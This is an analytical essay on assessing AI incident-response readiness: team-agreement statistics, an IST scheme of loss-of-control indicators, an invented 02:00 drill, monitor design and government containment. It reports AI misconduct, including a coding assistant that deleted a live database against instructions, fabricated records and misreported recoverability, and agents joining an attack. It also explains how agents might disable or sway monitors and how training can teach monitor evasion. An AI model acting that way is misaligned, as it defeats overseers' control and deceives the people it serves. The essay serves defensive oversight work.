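The simplest way to test shared understanding is to give people the same cases and see whether they classify them alike. Suppose an assessor writes 20 one-page cases, some based on real incidents and others invented, each describing what responders would know at a given moment. They include clear emergencies, harmless oddities, and several cases near the threshold for activating the emergency plan. A developer's response team and its cloud host's response team each receive the threshold and the cases, and work without contacting each other. They have three minutes per case to decide whether to activate the plan, and they write down their first action and their reason.

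| | Host's team activates | Host's team does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's team activates | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Developer's team does not | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 8 | 12 | 20 |

The teams agree on 6 + 8 = 14 cases, so their observed agreement is 14/20, or 0.70. Some of this agreement could be due to chance. The developer's team activates the plan in half the cases and the host's team in 40 per cent of them. If each team had activated the plan at random at these rates, both would have activated it in 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 of the cases and neither in 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, which gives a chance agreement of 0.50.

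Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the teams achieved:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed a widely used set of labels in 1977 that describes 0.40 as "fair", though they admitted that their divisions were arbitrary. For an emergency plan, "fair" overstates how good this level of agreement is. At least one team would activate the plan in 12 of the 20 cases, but both would do so in only 6. So in half of the cases where either organisation starts the emergency response, the other carries on as usual. The developer's engineers might call the host for help and reach someone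 who has not woken the network team and sees no reason to.

How much harm disagreement between the teams does depends on the rule for activating the plan. The plan starts in 6 cases if both teams must agree, and in 12 if either team can start it for both. Disagreement does less harm under the second rule because one team can catch an emergency the other has missed, although there will be more false alarms. This rule works only if each team has promised to act on the other's call even when it would not have made that call.

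The six disagreements are more useful than the score. If the four cases where only the developer's team activated the plan all involve test machines, the host may believe that the threshold doesn't apply to tests, and adding one sentence to the plan could settle the question. If the teams agreed on the facts but differed about the danger, someone with authority over both teams may have to decide how many false alarms to accept.

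Twenty cases are enough to find such problems but not to measure kappa well. The usual approximation gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0 to 0.8 here, so the teams' true agreement could be close to chance or quite good. With 200 cases in the same proportions, the interval would be about 0.27 to 0.53. If kappa rose from 0.40 to 0.55 after a training day, with 20 cases each time, that would be very weak evidence that agreement had improved.

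Kappa can also be low when emergencies are rare, even if two teams agree on most cases. Suppose two teams judge 100 cases drawn from ordinary operations. Both activate the plan in 1 case and neither does in 94, while one team alone activates it in 3 and the other alone in 2. They agree on 95 per cent of the cases, yet kappa is only about 0.26, because two teams that rarely activate the plan would nearly always agree by chance. Both figures are correct, but the 95 per cent comes almost entirely from cases in which neither team acted, and it obscures that they acted together in only one of the six cases in which either did. An assessor should therefore publish the full table of counts alongside kappa. For a scale with several levels, weighted kappa treats a disagreement between Levels 1 and 4 as worse than one between Levels 1 and 2.

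### Agreement on the wrong answer

Even perfect agreement doesn't show that people are right. Suppose both teams had activated the plan in the same 10 of the 20 cases, giving a kappa of 1, but independent experts had judged 15 cases to be emergencies, including those 10. The teams would have missed the same five emergencies, a third of the total, so neither could have corrected the other.

People who have attended the same training and watch the same monitor are especially likely to share a mistake. In the foreword to Wohlstetter's book, the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that the danger lies in "a poverty of expectations", a routine preoccupation with a few dangers that may be familiar rather than likely. If a developer's staff have rehearsed only for agents that break into servers, they may all dismiss the danger of a chatbot that is feeding a user's delusions.

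The assessor can guard against this by asking outside experts to write some of the cases and agree on reference answers before the teams begin. The experts must not know how the real incidents ended either, or they will treat things as obvious that were unclear at the time. The assessor can then report how often each team matched the reference answers and how often the teams matched each other. The experts may also be wrong, particularly about kinds of events that have never happened.

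### Seven indicators of loss of control

The same method can test whether a published warning scheme is clear enough to use. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, applies a warning technique that intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and troop deployments. An *indicator* is something to watch for, such as an AI system resisting shutdown, and an *indication* is evidence that it is happening, such as a log of a system doing so. Grabo's *Warning Intelligence*, a monograph on how governments recognise coming threats, argues that collecting evidence is important but that interpreting it and acting on it are crucial. Observers who interpret the same log differently will issue different warnings.

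The IST report proposes seven indicators. The last column of this table gives likely sources of disagreement, which are not part of the IST scheme.

| Indicator | Meaning | Where two observers might differ |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Covertly pursuing misaligned goals while appearing aligned | They have to infer a hidden goal from behaviour |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable users or weakly supervised settings | Ordinary persuasion shades into manipulation |
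| Deception | Systematically creating false beliefs, by misstatement or omission | A false statement may be a simple error |
| Self-preserving behaviour | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | Logs can show a blocked shutdown but rarely the reason for it |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Seeking access, tools or human help beyond authorised limits | Very little, if the operator has written the limits down |
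| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing an unintended objective learned in training | They must know the intended objective and rule out incompetence |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually losing alignment over repeated use | One incident cannot show it, so they need earlier measurements |

Two observers could disagree widely about one of the report's own cases. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite instructions to change nothing, and created over 4,000 false user records. It also wrongly told the user that the data could not be restored, which delayed the recovery. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues see indicators of deception, self-preserving behaviour and scheming in this case. A stricter observer might agree that the system was deceptive, because the records and the statement were false, but want more evidence before concluding that it had a hidden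 goal or was trying to avoid correction.

The difference matters because the report proposes warning levels from 0 to 5. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use. The criteria for Level 4 include three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. The report describes the database deletion as isolated and quickly contained, which suggests Level 2, but it also finds three indicators, concealment and harm, which suggests Level 4. It is also unclear whether an event must meet all the criteria on the first line of Level 4, which include widespread incidents, or only one. The report does not assign a current level, so readers have no official example to follow.

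Some of the disagreement comes from overlapping definitions. Concealing an error counts as self-preserving behaviour, but it can also be deception by omission, and it could be scheming if the system was evading oversight. One act can therefore supply all three indicators that the "convergence" criterion requires, even though it is only one piece of evidence. The report's coding is also inconsistent. Its definition of scheming lists missing or inconsistent reasoning traces as a sign, but it classes research on models that conceal their reasoning only as self-preserving behaviour. It says that all seven indicators have appeared in practice, but it assigns unauthorised resource acquisition to none of its 11 groups of cases. One group includes a model that recruited a human worker under false pretences, which fits that indicator's definition fairly well.

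Two observers probably could not apply the seven indicators in the same way as they are now defined, except for unauthorised resource acquisition and the more blatant kinds of self-preserving behaviour. This judgement comes from reading the definitions, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report no test of agreement between observers. Such a test would take little effort. Two people could read the same 30 incident records, answer yes, no or "cannot tell" for each indicator, and calculate kappa for each one. The records would have to include enough examples of every indicator, because kappa can be misleading when events are rare.

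People would probably agree more if they were asked about a system's conduct instead of its motive. "Did the system make a false statement about its own actions?" is easier to answer than "Was it deceptive?", and responders can act on the answer without settling what the system was trying to achieve. However, conduct alone may not distinguish a clumsy system from a dangerous one, so specialists would still have to examine the motive later.

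### Asking questions during an exercise

Written cases give people all the facts at once. In a real incident, people have to gather the facts while doing other work, and they can come to understand events differently from one another. Mica Endsley, an engineer who studied fighter pilots, developed the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique to measure this. The experimenter pauses a simulation without warning, hides the displays, and asks each person what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The experimenter then compares the answers with the simulation's true state.

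An assessor might pause an AI exercise at minute 12 and ask six participants how many copies of the agent are still running. The correct answer is two. Four people say none, one says two, and one doesn't know, so only one of the six is right. Six of the 15 possible pairs of participants gave the same answer, so pairwise agreement is 40 per cent, all of it on the false belief that the danger has passed. The person who answered "don't know" is less of a risk than the four who were confident, because she might still check.

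Pausing an exercise to ask questions interrupts the work, and a question about running copies of the AI system may prompt someone to look for them afterwards. An assessor can reduce this prompting by mixing in questions about unimportant details. Asking by phone while the exercise continues avoids the pause but adds to busy participants' workload.

### Surveys of how people see the threat

To measure shared understanding, a survey has to describe a specific event and ask respondents what they would do, what the other organisation would do, and who would decide. Suppose that 16 of a developer's 20 responders expect the cloud host to cut off a misbehaving agent without being asked, while 8 of the host's 10 responders say they would wait for a written request. An assessor who surveyed only one group would find 80 per cent agreement and miss the conflict. Finding it requires comparing what the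 developer's responders expect with what the host's responders intend to do.

Few recent surveys of AI risk have measured whether people share an understanding of the threat. In *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts. More than three-quarters agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Field found that the experts fell into two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. The survey is good evidence that experts differ in their vocabulary and their estimates of danger, but a cloud engineer can isolate a machine without knowing the term "instrumental convergence".

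The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* ranks "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" thirtieth among global risks over two years and fifth over ten, the largest rise of any risk. In more than 20 countries, respondents put it among their five greatest risks for the next two years. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, who relay these results, do not give the sample sizes. They also describe two tabletop exercises that IST ran to test whether policymakers understand loss of control less well than developers and researchers do. They conclude that a real gap in knowledge and perception exists, but they publish no scores showing its size.

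None of this work measures shared understanding directly. Field's experts and the Forum's respondents did not classify the same incident or predict how another organisation would respond to it. Two officials could both rank AI as the fifth-greatest risk but be thinking of different events, and officials who disagree about how serious the risk is could all know whom to call in an incident.

### Comparing if-then plans

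An assessor can also examine the expectations written into organisations' plans. Mengesha proposes a "note-exchange", in which developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and governments tell each other before a crisis how they would respond to particular events. They would disclose what would trigger each action and the reasoning that connects the two. In the fuller version, a public authority would keep a registry of scenarios, and each organisation would file its thresholds, actions and committed resources in a standard, time-stamped form. Reviewers would look for gaps and overlaps.

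A small version needs only one scenario and a few willing organisations. For example, an agent is trying to log in to a stranger's server, and the developer's stop command has failed. The developer, the cloud host and a government agency each write, without consulting the others, who would act, on what trigger, within what time, and what they expect the other two to do. The assessor then checks every expectation against the plan of the organisation that is supposed to meet it:

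- The developer expects the host to isolate the machines within 5 minutes of a call from the duty engineer. The host's plan requires a request from a named executive.
- The host expects the developer to warn the server's owner. The developer's plan says the same.
- The government agency expects the host to notify it. The host's plan leaves this to the developer.

Only one of these three expectations has a match. If the complete plans contained 12 expectations and 7 of them matched, the score would be 58 per cent, but the assessor should not treat all 12 as equally important. A mismatch about who can isolate the machines could make the whole response fail, while one about who drafts the press statement could be resolved later. After the organisations have revised their plans, the assessor should repeat the comparison with a different scenario, since they may have fixed only the mismatches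 that the first one exposed.

Mengesha supports the proposal with experiments in which people had to pool money to avoid a catastrophic loss. When they did not know the threshold for the loss, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted it to succeed. He attributes this to uncertainty about what the others would do. Exchanging plans reduces that uncertainty without requiring anyone to settle how likely the catastrophe is. However, the experiments concerned climate thresholds, and people playing for small stakes may behave differently from companies protecting trade secrets.

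Companies have reasons to keep their plans vague. A precise trigger limits what managers can do later, and a detailed plan may reveal a weakness to a competitor or an attacker. Mengesha suggests restricting access to the filings, rewarding good plans with benefits such as eligibility for government contracts, and using bonds that an organisation would forfeit if it failed to act on its own trigger. He also warns that organisations may file plans they lack the capacity or intention to carry out. Comparing the documents cannot reveal this, even when the plans match closely.

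## Checking a developer's capacity to respond

Two organisations can exchange matching plans and still be unable to carry them out, so an assessor has to inspect the people, authority, tools, plans and information that a response needs. The ten practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 can serve as an inspection list. They are voluntary and have no pass mark, so the assessor has to decide what counts as proof. Developers have some reason to cooperate, because the lawyers who summarised the practices for the National Law Review expect the practices to become the benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably.

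### Ten practices as an inspection list

The practices in the first column are the agencies' own. The other two columns are suggestions for an assessor.

| Practice | Evidence to request | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| *Prepare:* 1. Technical controls | Everything one named agent can reach, compared with what its task needs | The agent has extra access and nobody can explain why |
| 2. Staff and organisation | Severity criteria, the last drill's records, tonight's duty roster | The roster names somebody who has left |
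| *Detect:* 3. Monitoring | A live test in which staff plant a forbidden action | No alarm sounds, or nobody reads it |
| 4. Securing the monitors | An attempt to switch off the monitor from the agent's own account | The attempt works, or agents keep running without a monitor |
| *Respond:* 5. Evidence | A full reconstruction of one past run that the assessor picks | Actions are missing, or the model's weights are gone |
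| 6. Shutdown | A timed stop of a whole group of agents | One agent, or one of its passwords, still works |
| *Recover:* 7. Verified containment | The record of the last decision to restart | The team with the deadline approved its own restart |
| *Report:* 8. Affected parties | A test call to an outside organisation | Staff can find only a general enquiries address |
| 9. Government | The contact's name and number, and a draft report | Staff first have to ask a lawyer whom to call |
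| 10. The public | A published account of an earlier incident | The account omits what the agent did |

The agencies want developers to design their controls expecting that agents will often find and use weaknesses. An assessor should therefore ask what would happen if each control failed. For example, if a list of permitted addresses is the only barrier between a test machine and the internet, one mistake in the list opens a path between them.

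Controls are also worth testing from the inside, because a diagram of them may be wrong. TechRadar reports that some machines in Anthropic's tests were connected to the live internet because of a misunderstanding between the company and its evaluation partner. The models had been told they were in an offline simulation. Someone at one of those machines could have found the connection in a minute by trying to load a web page.

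### Severity criteria, drills and outside reports

A developer needs criteria for rating the severity of incidents and near-misses, and its staff have to use them. An assessor can ask for the last 20 alerts and the severity level that staff gave each one. If all 20 were given the lowest level, the alerts may all have been minor, or staff may not be using the criteria. The assessor can also check the near-miss log. A developer that has run thousands of agents for a year and recorded no near-misses has probably failed to record them.

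The agencies ask for drills that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting. Many drills probably end when the agent stops, so they don't test recovery or reporting. The assessor should ask for the times staff recorded and for at least one thing that went wrong, since a drill in which everything worked was probably too easy.

Developers also need a channel for outsiders to report an incident. The owner of a server may notice a strange login before the developer does, and then has to reach somebody who can stop the agent. To test the channel, an assessor can pose as such an owner, with the consent of one senior manager, and write to the developer at 02:00 on a Sunday: "One of your machines has been logging in to our server since midnight. Here are the address and the times." The assessor then measures how long the message takes to reach somebody with authority to stop the agent. The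 message could easily sit with the press office until Monday, or get an automatic reply saying the company pays rewards only for flaws in its own products.

Preparation also involves people outside the response team. Independent evaluators should examine the controls and monitors, and senior leaders should start a training run only if they are satisfied with its risks. One risk assessment may cover several runs, which saves work, but an old assessment can then be used for an agent that has since gained new tools. The best evidence that leaders read these assessments is a run they delayed or changed because of one.

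### Monitors that agents cannot reach

The agencies advise developers to keep agents away from monitoring processes and logs, so that an agent cannot switch off its own monitor. They also advise watching several layers at once (the model, the software around it, the machine and the network), because one layer may record an action that another misses. Participants in NIST's May workshop warned that ordinary security tools may miss changes in a model's behaviour and actions that an agent had no permission to take, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. But SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program* predicts that a separate set of tools would become a second console that nobody watches, and recommends feeding the agents' records into the system that security staff already use.

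The developer should also attack its own monitors before relying on them. Many monitors are language models that read what an agent writes, so that text could influence the monitor's verdict. The agencies advise developers to treat the agent's text as potentially hostile.

Staff on duty see no alerts when the monitor is broken, just as they see none when nothing is wrong, so they can't tell the two apart. One remedy is to have the monitor send a signal every minute and have the agents pause automatically if the signal stops. The assessor can test this by switching the monitor off and checking whether the agents pause.

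Staff can test how much a monitor catches by planting events for it to detect. For example, they might perform 30 forbidden but harmless actions from an agent's account and count the alarms. Even 30 alarms would leave some doubt, because a monitor that misses one event in 20 still has a 21 per cent chance (0.95³⁰) of catching all 30. The test also gives little evidence about how well the monitor catches kinds of behaviour that staff did not think to plant.

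The agencies also suggest canaries, which are decoys such as a password that no task needs. Any use of the password suggests that an agent has gone outside its task, so a canary should produce few false alarms. However, it provides no information about an agent that never comes across it.

### Evidence, shutdown and credentials

A model keeps changing during training, so within hours the version that misbehaved may no longer exist unless somebody has saved its weights. In an ordinary computer break-in, by contrast, investigators can usually study the program that did the damage. The agencies want developers to preserve the weights, along with any intermediate checkpoints (copies saved during training) and logs that an investigation needs. The logs should include actions that the controls blocked, because these show what an agent was attempting and may reveal a near-miss.

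Investigators cannot make up for missing records by running the model again, because it may respond differently to the same input. Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) therefore recommends keeping the raw outputs. To test the records, an assessor can pick a run from last month and give the developer four hours to reconstruct it. SC Media's list of what agent investigations need can serve as the marking scheme:

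- the prompt and its context
- the tools available to the agent
- a log of its actions and decisions
- a record of who gave it authority
- its outputs and where they went
- a snapshot of its configuration

Retention is a common weak point because saved weights take up a lot of storage and privacy rules may require the company to delete users' data. The National Law Review advises companies to settle such conflicts before an incident. People should verify the key facts. If investigators use an AI model to help read the logs, the agencies recommend cross-checking with one from a different family, since a model closely related to the one under investigation might miss the same things.

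Automatic shutdown saves the minutes a person would need to wake up and read an alert. The agencies want it to stop the affected runs and pause similar agents. An assessor can ask for a drill in which staff order an agent to stop, then check that it has lost its access and is no longer doing anything. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls this a stand-down drill. The article says agents must also be tested in teams, and cites the July attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents took part although they should have been working separately. The developer's stopping time is the time until the last agent stops, so it is an hour if 199 of 200 agents stop within ten seconds and the last one runs for an hour.

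Stopping everything can also do harm, so someone has to decide in advance what can be stopped safely. In slides for the May workshop, Saul (2026) advises every organisation to draw up a containment decision tree showing what it can isolate without breaking production and the consequences of doing nothing. With the tree, the engineer on duty doesn't have to work this out during an incident.

An agent that has stopped may leave working credentials behind. A credential is a password, key or token that lets a program use a service, and anyone with a copy can keep using it. The agencies advise developers to revoke any credentials they control that the agent accessed, rebuild the machines it compromised, and remove anything that would restore its access later. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* relays a measure from an expert at BeyondTrust, a company that sells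 identity security. The measure is how quickly the organisation can list every credential a given agent could use. BeyondTrust profits from worry about credentials, but the measure is sound. An assessor can time the developer making the list, check the agent's logs for credentials missing from the list, and then try to log in with one the developer says it has revoked.

### Restarting without teaching concealment

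Before a restart, the developer should rebuild from copies it knows to be sound and test its controls. Replaying the agent's recorded actions shows only whether the monitor now recognises those actions. The agent may act slightly differently next time, so the developer should also replay altered versions.

Incidents during training pose a problem with no real equivalent in ordinary computer security. Training rewards some behaviour and penalises other behaviour, so the developer's response to an incident may change what the model learns. Lebanon24, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that OpenAI's researchers attributed the behaviour of the agents in the Hugging Face attack to training that had rewarded it. A developer that continues training unchanged after such an incident may reinforce the same behaviour.

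A developer can try to remove a behaviour by penalising it in training, but it can penalise only what it detects. Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut in 100 of 1,000 training runs, and a monitor catches 60 of them. The developer penalises those 60 and continues training. In the next 1,000 runs the monitor catches only 2, which looks like a fall of 97 per cent. But a second monitor, which the developer kept out of training, finds 45 shortcuts in the same runs. Training has cut the misbehaviour by about half, but it has also taught the model to evade the first monitor, whose catch rate has dropped from 60 per cent to about 4.

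The agencies call the alternative "training-safe recovery", meaning recovery designed to neither reinforce the behaviour that led to the incident nor make such behaviour harder to detect. A developer might return to a checkpoint from before the incident, remove the affected runs from the training data, and keep at least one monitor out of training. The earlier checkpoint may already have the same tendency, which is another reason to investigate the cause before restarting.

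An assessor should ask which incident records the developer allows in training, who approves their use, and what independent check the developer runs afterwards. A developer fails this test if it uses the same monitor to train the model and to show that the training worked.

### An alert at 02:00

In this invented case, the developer uses the four-level severity scale set out earlier.

At 02:00 an agent uses a decoy password and an alarm sounds. An automatic rule stops the agent and pauses the 11 others on the same task. Nobody has to approve this, because the head of security signed the rule months ago. The duty engineer answers her phone at 02:04, sees that the alarm is real, and declares a Level 2 incident on her own authority.

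By 02:10 she still can't rule out that the agent reached somebody outside, so the incident moves to Level 3 and authority passes to the incident lead. He answers at 02:12 and orders the engineer to cut outside network access for every agent running the same model. The manager of a large training run objects that she will lose a day's work. Under the plan, she can report the loss but can't veto the order. The engineer cuts the access at 02:17, three minutes before the deadline.

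The security officer now takes charge of the evidence. She saves the machines' memory, the logs and the model's weights, and nobody may wipe or reuse the machines without her signature. At 02:35 she finds that the agent logged in to a small firm's file server with one of the firm's passwords. She revokes the developer's own credentials, but only the firm can revoke that password. The incident lead phones the firm at 02:50, 20 minutes before his deadline, and gives its administrator the account name and the times and source address of the logins. The administrator closes the account at 03:05.

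At 05:30 the government liaison officer calls the agency on her contact list. She reports what the agent did and what the company doesn't yet know, without waiting for the chief executive to approve the wording. The head of communications publishes a short notice that afternoon, after the incident lead has checked the facts.

Over the next two days, investigators find that the agent first went outside its task at 01:22, so the company took 38 minutes to notice. The head of training proposes to resume from a checkpoint saved before 01:22, with the affected runs removed. On the fifth day, the security officer replays the incident against the repaired monitor, which raises the alarm at 01:23. She also tries 20 altered versions of the incident, and the monitor is late on two.

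The chief operating officer, whose bonus does not depend on the training schedule, decides whether to restart. She allows it on the sixth day, provided that the agents have no outside access and staff watch the first 48 hours. She records the two late alarms as a risk she has accepted. If the security officer had refused to certify the controls, the chief operating officer could not have overruled her alone.

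An assessor can turn this into separate interviews with the people concerned, describing each step and asking who decides. If the duty engineer and the training manager both say the 02:12 decision is theirs, the assessor has found a gap that would have delayed the response.

### The Coalition for Secure AI's framework

The Coalition for Secure AI, a project hosted by the standards body OASIS Open, published its framework a year before the US guidance. The framework is more specific than that guidance about who does what. A sample matrix lists who carries out each task, who answers for it, whom they must consult and whom they must inform. An engineer declares the incident and takes the model offline, and the incident commander answers for both. The matrix also lists the legal department among those to consult before taking a model offline. If a company copied this literally, its engineer would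 have to reach a lawyer first, even at night, but the coalition tells users to adapt the matrix. The matrix has no row for restarting the model, although the framework elsewhere calls for leaders' approval during recovery.

The framework also sets a schedule, which the US guidance does not do, at least in its practice on drills. It recommends quarterly tabletop exercises, hands-on drills that measure response times, and a review within one to two weeks of resolving an incident.

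The framework's main limitation is that it mostly assumes an attacker is involved. Its questions for investigators include whether the attacker altered any prompts and whether sensitive information could have leaked to him. Its list of incidents includes "rogue agentic AI", but the example is an agent that closes a curtain when the user says "thanks". A developer that prepared only with this framework would be well prepared for prompt injection and poisoned data, but much less prepared for an agent that breaks into another company's server on its own initiative.

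Other companies had noticed this gap in existing guidance. Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST, in filings summarised by the Technology Policy Institute (2026), that the established definitions of an incident do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm.

Two of the coalition's recommendations could be harmful in a control incident. It recommends making forensic copies before containment, which is reasonable when the model has been attacked but gives a misbehaving agent more time. It also suggests using material from incidents in later training. That may make a model more resistant to attackers, but after a control incident it is the step that training-safe recovery is supposed to regulate. A developer could sensibly take its roles and drill schedule from the coalition, and its rules for stopping and retraining agents from the US agencies.

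### What developers disclose

Outsiders can see little of this capacity. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, looked for evidence of it in November 2025 as part of an index of AI companies. It searched eight companies' public material for serious incident reporting frameworks, promises to notify governments, reports on misuse, and information sharing with other companies. It also sent the companies a survey.

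The entry on serious-incident frameworks reads "No information found" for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. For the three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, FLI cites national rules that require providers to remove unlawful content and report it to the authorities. Those rules concern a model's output, and FLI notes that they are not directly tied to catastrophic events.

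OpenAI and Z.ai went further in their survey answers. OpenAI said it had formal response plans, escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call staff, and could quickly withdraw a model worldwide. It had done so with an update that made GPT-4o too flattering. The passages FLI published give no times. Z.ai said it could return to an earlier model worldwide within 12 hours and had tested this in the past year. It also said it had held a live emergency drill and had a named incident commander, a round-the-clock roster and 24-hour government contacts.

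Z.ai's answer is the best of the eight on paper, but it is the company's own account, and FLI reports no independent check of it. An assessor would want to see the drill's log and the current on-call roster. Even if the answer is accurate, 12 hours may be fast enough to withdraw a flawed chatbot but far too slow to stop an agent that is copying files from someone's server. "No information found" is weak evidence that a company is unprepared, because it may keep a good response plan private.

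A later edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, from July 2026, grades nine companies. Overall, Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Z.ai a D-. For information sharing, Anthropic received a B+ and Z.ai a D. The information-sharing grade combines ten indicators, and a company that publishes a lot could earn a good one even if it is slow to stop an agent. The index is useful for deciding what to ask a company, but it cannot replace an inspection.

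Developers' safety frameworks also contain few promises about response. In the versions that FLI examined, Anthropic promised to notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protections than the company's second safety level provides. Google DeepMind said that it aimed to share information with the authorities if a model reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. Both statements concern what a model could do, and neither commits the company to stopping an agent within a stated time or to telling a server's owner that an agent has broken in. The texts may have changed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports FLI's finding that the largest companies have weakened key safety commitments. An assessor should use the version in force on the day of the inspection and note which promises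 have been removed since the previous inspection.

### The organisations that agents reach

A Mitiga co-founder objects in TechRadar that the US guidance serves the laboratories and neglects their victims. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test agents, but none of the outside organisations he lists was doing either when another company's agent reached it. He also points out that the guidance's monitoring layers leave out identity, meaning the accounts and tokens an agent uses to act on other people's systems. The records of those accounts often belong to the affected organisation, and the agent did not write them. Finally, the guidance tells developers to revoke the credentials they control, which leaves the victim to find and revoke the rest.

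He overstates the neglect a little. The guidance asks developers to open a channel for outsiders' reports, to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including systems it used only to reach others, and to share timelines and transcripts with them. But all of this depends on the developer. If the developer doesn't notice the incident, it notifies nobody, and the firm with the compromised server has only general guidance on break-ins.

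The agencies say this is a first step. Later phases may address agentic AI more broadly, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to update its main incident-response manual. One part of the update would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. NIST also plans to set up a community where organisations can compare lessons, and to work on what AI systems should log. Starting with the laboratories makes sense, because there are few of them and they can stop an agent at its source. However, agents have already reached outsiders, and the second part of the manual update, which would help most here, is only under consideration.

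Organisations can follow some of the Mitiga executive's advice without new guidance. They can publish a security contact that a developer could find at night and put notification terms in their contracts with AI suppliers. They can also keep access logs for longer than the 90 days he describes as typical, because developers have sometimes taken nearly that long to give notice.

An assessor can test a developer's incident notices by running a drill with an outside firm. Staff log in to the firm's server from a test account, and the developer then notifies the firm as it would in a real incident. The firm has an hour to find the login in its records using only the notice. If the developer writes that "an agent may have accessed your systems in recent weeks", the firm will probably fail, and the developer will learn that its notices need an account name, an address and a time.

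## Checking a government's capacity to respond

In the invented case, the developer's liaison officer calls a government agency at 05:30. The official who answers has to work out whether the event is serious, whether other companies are in danger, and whether the government should act. Governments can take steps that developers can't, such as warning a whole industry, ordering a cloud company to disconnect a customer, or asking another state for help. An assessor has to find out whether the government could take these steps in time.

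### What a government needs

| Need | Question for the assessor to ask | A weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | How would you learn of an incident that the developer had missed or didn't want to report? | "The company would tell us" |
| Technical judgement | Who can read an agent's logs tonight and tell you whether it is still running? | A list of advisers who work on weekdays |
| Legal authority | Which law lets you order a cloud company to cut off a customer, and who signs the order? | A general power that no lawyer has checked for this use |
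| A lead agency | Who decides if two departments disagree? | Each department names itself |
| Means of containment | What can you isolate, and how long did it take when you last tried? | Nobody has tried |
| Contacts with companies | Can you reach the duty officers of the main developers and cloud companies within 15 minutes? | The numbers of their lobbyists |
| Contacts with other states | Who answers at night in the other capital, and when did you last exchange a test message? | The embassy's switchboard |

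A delay in any step delays the whole response. A company has to detect, judge and stop an incident before it causes serious harm. A government also needs time to obtain legal authority. Suppose a report arrives after three hours, experts take two hours to judge it, lawyers and a minister take six to approve an order, and the cloud company takes half an hour to carry it out. The total is 11.5 hours. Doubling the cloud company's speed would save only 15 minutes, while having lawyers draft the order months earlier, so that the minister only had to sign it, might save five hours.

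### Warning

Somani and colleagues found that governments depend heavily on developers for warning. Developers test their models before release and monitor them afterwards, and independent evaluators validate little of this work. A model may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. Anyone who downloads an open model can modify it and run it without monitoring. Researchers do not agree on which abilities could lead to a loss of control, or which signs would give the best warning of one.

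The RAND team recommends that governments agree with developers on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. It also recommends that they track computing resources, consider making incident reports compulsory, and set up protected channels for employees to disclose dangers. The employee channels may be the most useful of these measures for warning, because they work even when managers choose to say nothing. Tracking computing resources could reveal a large unexplained training run, but a single agent on a few rented machines would be hard to notice.

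Early warning matters because containment gets harder with time. Somani and colleagues consider firewalls and malware detection essential but possibly insufficient. They warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. They want developers to prepare "rapid and flexible" containment measures, which is a sensible aim, but an assessor would need to set a time limit in minutes.

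### Containing a loss of control

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, considers how to respond once AI systems are operating outside anyone's control. If regaining control is impossible, no response plan can help, and society can only rely on resilience it built beforehand. If it is possible but extremely costly, governments need a plan, and he argues that the right one depends on whether the loss of control is accidental or adversarial.

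In an accidental case, no system is trying to escape control. For example, many AI systems might compete for electricity or money and react to one another faster than people can intervene. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for such cases, meaning automatic interventions that separate the systems and can be reset quickly by people. US stock exchanges already use circuit breakers, which halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent in a day before mid-afternoon. In an adversarial case, a system works against the people trying to stop it. Gruetzemacher recommends escalation for these cases, in which officials deliberately impose increasingly severe measures and keep each one in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

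He sorts the measures into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt:

- Class 0 disrupts at most a single data centre.
- Class 1 shuts down parts of networks or cloud services, or disables autonomous robots.
- Class 2 shuts down critical infrastructure such as power.

Officials may not know the cause in the first hour, so they may be unable to match the plan to it. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the two kinds can overlap, but his framework leaves out detection and verification, both of which officials need to choose between the two plans. A circuit breaker that reset itself after 15 minutes would be fine for a runaway market but dangerous if an AI system were waiting for the connection to return. To avoid guessing, a government could make disconnection automatic but require a named person to approve reconnection, at least until investigators have ruled out an adversary.

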